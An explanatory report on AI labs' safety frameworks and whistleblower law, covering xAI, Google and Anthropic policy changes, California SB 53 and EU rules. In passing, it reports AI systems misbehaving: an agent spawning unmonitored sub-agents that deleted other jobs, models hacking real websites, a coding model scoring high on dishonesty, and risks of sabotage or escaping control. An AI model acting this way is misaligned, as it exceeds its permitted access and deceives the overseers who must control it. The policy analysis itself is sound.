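Broader studies of whether companies keep their promises have the same limitation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. A company could score badly because it broke its promises or because it kept them but published no evidence.

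Once a lab does publish, outsiders can make more serious allegations. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on that test. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors the labs' safety practices, noticed the discrepancy in xAI's own documents.

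xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher disagrees, arguing that the risk of losing control is if anything greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Whoever is right, this dispute is about how a model behaved rather than whether a file was online. Critics could raise it only because xAI had published both the limit and the score, which gives a lab that wants to avoid such allegations a reason to publish less.

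### Both companies' releases in 2026

Google and xAI now routinely publish model cards. California law has required large developers to do so since January 2026. Google has published its cards more promptly, as the table shows.

| Model | Public release | First model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Probably 20 August 2025 | About six weeks |
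| Grok 4.20 | 31 March 2026, after a public beta | 7 April 2026 | 7 days, or about seven weeks from the start of the beta |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | None |

At least one of Google's 2026 updates is disputed. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that the group asked whether Google had published any new evaluations.

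A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days with no published evaluation of it. The rule concerns running evaluations rather than publishing them, so this would not prove a breach. Outsiders cannot check whether Google ran the further tests in time.

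xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, says that it publishes detailed cards for all its frontier models. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reported tests for deception, hacking and knowledge useful for biological weapons. It also said that outside evaluators had examined an early version, but did not name them. The UK parliamentarians had complained about the same omission at Google.

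SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is much longer, but it gives its "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities, and it opens with pages of coding and office benchmarks before it reaches the safety tests. Those tests found "enhanced cybersecurity-relevant capabilities", which customers could not read about until six days after the launch.

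## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: rules changed before a release

A lab accused of breaking its own rule can argue about what the rule meant, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro, or it can change the rule. Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had amended it eight times by July 2026. An amendment that took effect on 14 May 2025 narrowed the security standard that applied to Claude Opus 4, eight days before the company released the model.

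### How staff can report a breach

One employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, had taken over the post. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and handles reports that someone has broken it. If an employee thinks the officer wrongly approved a release, the officer may therefore be the one who decides what the rule means.

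Anthropic has added some protection against this. Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, had staff report anonymously to the officer. Staff can now choose who receives a report, and the choices must include an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" tell the public about such a breach but does not have to.

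In early 2026 the company also updated its separate policy on reporting breaches. According to Anthropic (2026), employees can now ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic has also ruled out exit agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024. Any non-disparagement clause it offers cannot stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no deadline for investigating a report and does not require Anthropic to delay a release in the meantime. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were sound.

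The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board decides on them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text and a record of the changes no later than the day they take effect, so it does not have to give outsiders advance notice. SB 53 has its own requirement to publish and justify changes, but Anthropic uses a separate framework to comply with that law, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically illegal.

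### Breaches and lapses Anthropic disclosed itself

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old rules and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step.
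- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It dealt with three of them partly by changing the rules. It extended the deadline to six months, clarified the ambiguous clause and replaced the numerical safety margin with a more general requirement. It responded to the missing techniques by starting to track the gaps. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

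Anthropic disclosed a much more serious lapse in August 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the company's own findings, reports that these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

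The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off logging of suspicious traffic as well as blocking. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. This suggests few people, if any, were seeking a weapon, though an automated search can miss things.

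Constantin does not report whether Anthropic considers this a breach of its policy, but there is a good case that it was. For most of the period, the rules allowed weaker filters for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users if Anthropic used access controls and monitoring instead. Contractors whom Anthropic had not vetted, and whose suspicious conversations it was not logging, hardly fit that exception. An employee who knew about the setting could have made a strong compliance allegation, but few people had reason to notice it because the logging was off.

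The August report also covered other failures. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who writes about the AI labs, reviews them in detail. In one, an employee's AI agent launched more agents, unmonitored, on computers holding very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed because the agent deleted other jobs running there. In another, filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data had been misconfigured for several model generations. Staff found the problem while investigating a recent model's behaviour. By Anthropic's account, neither discovery began with a report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

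In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company whether anyone inside or outside it had warned it of the risk. His office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered the question.

### The security change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes a deployment standard, which guards against misuse, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the model's weights. Both apply once a model could, for example, significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon.

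From October 2024, the security standard covered theft by Anthropic's employees as well as by criminals and other outsiders. The only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was behind them, and called the revision minor. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under ASL-3.

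Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, objected soon after the release. He pointed out that Anthropic counted employees as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, a group that might include a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep out organised criminals without meeting the original standard, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's access.

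Greenblatt also pointed out that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers theft by people like them, they can no longer use this test to tell whether the company is complying.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. The policy also called for ASL-3 security for a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, but Anthropic's main worry in that case was that the model might sabotage the company from within.

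This argument may well be right, but it did not depend on anything that happened in May 2025. Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it revised the standard and no ASL-3 release was imminent. Making the change a week before the standard first applied invited the suspicion that the company could not meet the old version, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that is true.

Anthropic also had an alternative under version 2.1. If it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until they were ready. Taking that route would have meant acknowledging that it did not yet meet the standard, and would have given staff something to measure progress against.

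Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to defining the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. For example, it had to decide what would count as ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. This was meant to keep it from setting the limits to suit a model it already wanted to sell. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Opus 4.

In the changelog, Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update defined part of the next stage by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and giving more detail on automated AI research. But critics could no longer argue that releasing Opus 4 without a full definition of ASL-4 would break the current policy.

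Outsiders could read both changes before the release, though one was easy to miss. Anthropic's public update page mentioned the new promise to reconsider the thresholds but not the old promise it replaced, which readers had to find in the changelog. The page did describe the security amendment, but in the eight days before the release, outsiders had little reason to connect a footnote about insiders with a model Anthropic had not yet launched. They also had no information about whether Anthropic's security met either version of the standard.

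The classifiers were already off on the contractor platforms while critics were debating the footnote. This problem began in the same month and was arguably more serious, but outsiders could not have found it by comparing versions of the policy.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next level.

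Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger protections are in the second group, and the company says it cannot commit to following them alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

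- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every company with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It must then delay until it matches their protections.

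A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

An employee had to know about Anthropic's model and its safeguards to allege a breach of the old promise. To allege a breach of either new promise, the employee would also need to know what evidence the company had about its rivals. Anthropic itself expects to often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

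Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while less careful companies continued, the less careful ones would determine how fast the field moved, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. The argument about competitors has some merit, but almost any company could use it at any time to justify continuing. A promise to pause is tested only when pausing would hurt the company, usually because of competition.

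Critics saw the rewrite as a retreat. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) listed it among the events of a turbulent six months, saying Anthropic had "weakened its own safety pledge". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he was concerned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The timing also raised questions. On 10 February, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, the rules then in force would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic replaced those rules two weeks later. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage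 by Opus 4.6, despite deciding that the model was below the threshold.

According to GovAI, the rewrite did not lower the protections already in place. It also introduced regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models, in which Anthropic must disclose noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from what it had previously described. The public learned about the contractor platforms from one of these reports. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but the amount of embarrassing information in the August one won him over.

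But the new rules also affect what counts as a breach. Anthropic promises either to follow the safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It could therefore let a safeguard lapse for months and still comply by disclosing the lapse in the next report. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so customers might already have been using the model for some time before the disclosure.

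### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defined the threshold for automated AI research more precisely; made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers |
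| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again; limited who is guaranteed an unredacted Risk Report; required Anthropic to disclose each redaction |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter or clearer. Version 3.1 revised wording that readers had called ambiguous, which shows that outsiders can influence the rules once they see them.

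Version 3.3 looks more like the May 2025 change. It took effect two weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mowshowitz worried that the new biological threshold covered only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts, and not other ways it might help. He thought the test results for Mythos 5 showed substantial help with biology and that Anthropic had "moved some goalposts" in interpreting them. But he credited the company with taking the danger very seriously and imposing "draconian" filters on biological topics. Its precautions were therefore stricter than the revised threshold might suggest.

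In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold for automated research if AI was greatly speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it by as much. The clarification matters because the threshold determines when the promises to delay can apply and when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted report.

Under the same version, Anthropic guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular-clearance staff as it had previously promised. The others get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, which are reasonable grounds for caution. But the policy relies on employees to object if the public report leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted one.

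On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), though that does not show that the criticism caused it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still called halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He described the company's new measures as voluntary steps that he hoped to formalise over time.

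Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic can therefore end the pause at any time without breaking the policy, unless one of the two situations involving competitors applies. An employee who thought Anthropic was resuming too soon could warn about the danger but would have no specific rule to cite.

### When a lab should be able to change its rules

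A lab needs some freedom to loosen its rules because, as Mowshowitz argues, a company that could never relax a rule would avoid writing strict ones. Anthropic's three-month testing deadline, for example, was worth changing because the company found that it pushed staff to test more often but less thoroughly. Mowshowitz objects that labs change their rules too easily, especially when a release is pending. He thinks they should sometimes keep a commitment even after they have come to think it is foolish.

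It also matters whether a lab reveals how it performed under the old rule. When Anthropic extended the testing deadline in October 2024, it disclosed that it had missed the original one, so readers could judge both the breach and the remedy. In May 2025 it explained why it was narrowing the security standard but did not say whether it was meeting the existing one. If it was not, the amendment removed a breach before anyone outside could allege it.

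Anthropic's security staff probably knew the answer. Before 14 May, they could have reported a shortfall as a possible obstacle to releasing an ASL-3 model. Afterwards, the standard no longer covered the same weakness, and the channel for reporting noncompliance was of little use to anyone who thought the amendment was the mistake. Anthropic could let staff keep reporting such shortfalls as noncompliance by applying looser rules only to models it had not yet begun testing, but its policy does not require this.

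## Legal protection and reporting channels in the United States and the European Union

When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, no law required it to follow its own safety policy. Since January 2026, California has required large labs to follow the safety frameworks they publish and has protected employees who report violations. The European Union has separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Both systems give employees somewhere outside the company to report concerns, but neither requires official approval before a lab releases a model.

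### What SB 53 requires of a lab

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" developers and have the heaviest duties. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others may well meet them, since labs do not always reveal how much computing power they use, and Anthropic already has a framework for complying with the law.

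Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the corresponding safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use, but the law does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage these risks, so a lab with a lax framework can fully comply.

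When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the summary, which need not appear before release day. Giving outside testers access to the model does not count as a release. Google's 22-day delay in publishing this information for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal, but outsiders still have no right to see anything before launch.

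SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a system card says filters against biological misuse were running at launch, but an engineer knows someone had switched them off. The lab may have broken the law twice, once by releasing the model without the filters and once by saying they were running. The false statement could be easier to prove, because nobody has to decide how much protection the framework required.

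Under SB 53, a lab can still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A lab could therefore loosen a safeguard a week before a launch and tell the public three weeks after the launch, although Anthropic's own policy does not allow such a delay. The law does not specify which version binds the lab until the new one is published.

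Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect them, so a watchdog group with good evidence has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to block a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and let the Attorney General ask a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

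### Who can report, and to whom

California already protected employees who report lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports information to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to fix the problem, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the law. SB 53 did not change that section, but it made following the framework a legal duty. As a result, an accountant who learns that a lab skipped a promised test can now report it with the same protection as a safety researcher.

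For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects a smaller group. "Covered employees" are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

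- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside this definition, however much damage it does. An employee would also have to estimate how many people might die, which is very hard for a new technology. It is also unclear who is "covered", and courts may have to decide. A broad reading includes anyone working on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading includes only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk.

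The gap that the Right to Warn signatories described therefore remains for most lab employees in California. Employees can allege noncompliance much more safely than they could in 2024, but a general warning from someone outside the safety team may be no safer.

Covered employees can make either kind of report to the Attorney General (who runs a whistleblower hotline), a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, and notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

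A large developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. It must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. LawAI thinks employees who are not covered are also legally protected if they use this process to report a violation, but the company might not give them access to it.

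SB 53 does not define "reasonable". A company could put its own lawyers in charge of the process, and the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she has a claim for retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

The law helps employees most by making it easier to prove why a company fired them. An employee who sues has to show only that her report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. An employee who wins can also recover her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, so a large lab has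 more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a confidential online portal where anyone can report a critical safety incident. The portal is of little use as an early check because a missing safeguard does not fit any of the four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a lab loses control of a model. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

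The office must review incident reports from developers but need not review those from the public. Incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office and the Attorney General must each produce an annual summary without names, which should give the first official evidence of how often people use these channels.

### The late amendments

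Lawmakers removed much of the bill's whistleblower protection in the final weeks. In early drafts, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify for protection, according to a San Francisco Public Press investigation, which dates the changes to between 2 and 5 September 2025. In other concessions to the bill's opponents, listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

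Several early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticized the law but credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring labs to post employees' rights in the workplace.

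Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations. He said that if the law covered too many people, more of them might use it "in an unfair way to the companies". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not say who had asked for them. He called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press found that American aviation, car and railway laws already protect such reports and also cover contractors.

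Employees can report a lab for breaking its framework even if nobody has come to harm. The list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered and what labs must tell the state, but it does not limit what employees can report. The newspaper therefore overstates one point when it reports that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees are protected only once someone has been hurt.

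The complaint that the law excludes contractors is stronger. Labs often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, and the expert panel that Newsom convened recommended protecting them. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press, and it already keeps those reports out of public records.

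### What the European Union requires, and when

The EU AI Act's safety duties generally apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to Kodama and Chen, while Meta declined and must show compliance by other means.

Companies send information to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, at three points:

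1. Under the Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This may be months before release, but the notice says little about safeguards.
2. Under the Code, it gives the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of adopting or changing it.
3. Also under the Code, it provides a Model Report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In some circumstances it can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

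The AI Office may therefore learn of a change to the rules weeks before the public in California would. But it normally doesn't receive the main evidence of whether a lab followed those rules until launch day, when everyone else gets the system card. Officials see more detail than the public, but they are not guaranteed time to read it before customers start using the model.

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Until August 2026, people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act generally had no specific protection under EU law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive now covers such breaches. Kodama and Chen explain that employees whose contracts are governed by EU law can enforce the directive's protection against retaliation.

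The Directive is broader than SB 53 in two ways that matter before a launch. It covers self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a worker can report before the company has broken the law.

Companies that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person learned of it through work for the company and had reasonable grounds to believe it. Retaliation includes dismissal, legal action and negative evaluations. The wording is not limited to employees or to people in Europe, so on its face it protects a contractor in San Francisco. But the Code is voluntary, and it is unclear whether a worker could enforce the promise in court. Signatories must also tell their workers about their whistleblower policy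 every year.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require a company to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A lab has much more reason to take the threat of a European fine seriously, even if the inquiry would not finish until long after a launch.

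### Laws that could change the position

No general federal law protects private-sector workers who warn that an AI model is dangerous. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with members of both parties on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

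In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill passed by the full House with a version from the Senate's Armed Services Committee, so the full Senate had probably not yet voted on the amendment. Neither the amendment nor the original bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. If neither is law when the current Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

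The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report inside the company, to a regulator or to Congress, and a company could not use a confidentiality agreement against them for doing so. Workers who proved retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

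Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify two gaps that bear on broken safety rules. First, the only legal violations the bill covers are those of federal law. A lab that ignores its own framework breaks California law rather than federal law, so an employee who reported this would have to show that it also posed a serious danger. Second, the danger must involve the company's "failure to appropriately respond". A lab that had opened even a superficial inquiry could argue that it had responded, and that the employee therefore had no protection.

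A broader draft, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, as well as sections on transparency and independent audits. Any federal law could affect SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court.

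New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives labs 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report safety incidents. To protect whistleblowers, New York relies on its existing employment law, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That law protects contractors and, according to LawAI, applies to a risk of significant harm to even one person. It is broader than California's on both counts, but the labs that have attracted most of the allegations so far are based in California.

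OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. It wanted the law to require labs to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary.

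The proposal could help with early detection even though, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI did not ask for changes to whistleblower protection. If a lab had a legal duty to monitor training, an employee could report, months before a model's release, that the lab had failed to do so. But the proposal was a request rather than a drafted bill, and California does not appear to have adopted it by early December. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions of which models and companies the law covers, but it need not address who counts as a whistleblower.

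### Three days before a launch

Suppose a lab in San Francisco plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, one of its testers finds that a filter against biological misuse does not work. The lab's framework requires a working filter before release, and she believes her colleagues intend to launch anyway.

SB 53 may not protect her, because it covers reports that a developer "has violated" the law, and on Monday the lab has not yet released anything without the filter. Its lawyers could argue that she reported only a plan to break the framework. Her case is stronger if the lab has already broken it, for example if the framework requires managers to check the filter before approving the launch and they approved it without doing so.

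If the tester is a covered employee, she can also report the danger itself. The law names a model that gives expert help with biological weapons as a risk, so she would not need to show that anyone had broken a rule. A product engineer who noticed the same fault might not be covered, and would then have only the first argument. The tester would also have only the first argument if the filter were meant to stop people from directing the model to commit cyberattacks.

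| Whom she tells | Does the law protect her? | What the recipient could do by Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague who can correct the problem | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a violation or, as a covered employee, a catastrophic danger | Repair the filter, or ask leadership to delay the launch |
| The anonymous internal channel | Yes, on the same terms | Alert leadership, though the law sets no deadline except a monthly update |
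| California's Attorney General | Yes, on the same terms | Question the lab and warn it of a penalty, but not block the release under SB 53 |
| The Office of Emergency Services | Yes, for a violation of law | Very little, since no incident has happened |
| The EU's AI Office | The lab has promised not to retaliate if it signed the Code; it is unclear whether California's protection extends to reports to a foreign regulator | Ask the lab for information |
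| A journalist | Not explicitly | Publish the story if she can supply enough proof |

Of the recipients in the table, only her manager is likely to be able to get the filter repaired in three days. She might do best to report to the manager in writing and to the Attorney General at the same time, which the law allows. The Attorney General could not stop the launch, but executives who knew that the state had been told would find it harder to claim later that they had acted in good faith. If the lab fired her on Tuesday, a judge could order it to take her back temporarily, but the order would not affect the release.

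If she worked in Dublin on an Irish contract, the Directive would solve the timing problem, because it covers breaches that are very likely to occur. But she would have to connect the filter with the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, since a company's framework is not EU law. She would have a more powerful regulator, but probably not a faster one. The Directive gives national authorities seven days just to acknowledge a report, and the AI Office would have to work much faster than that to intervene by Thursday. A tester at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London could not rely on US or EU employment protections and would depend on British law.

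Suppose instead that the tester is a freelance red-teamer. She can tell her contact at the lab, who has the same power to raise the alarm. But she has no right to use the anonymous channel, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her if the lab ends her contract. She could argue in court that she was really an employee, which might succeed if she had worked full-time for the lab for a long period, but that is too uncertain to rely on for a decision she has to make by Thursday.

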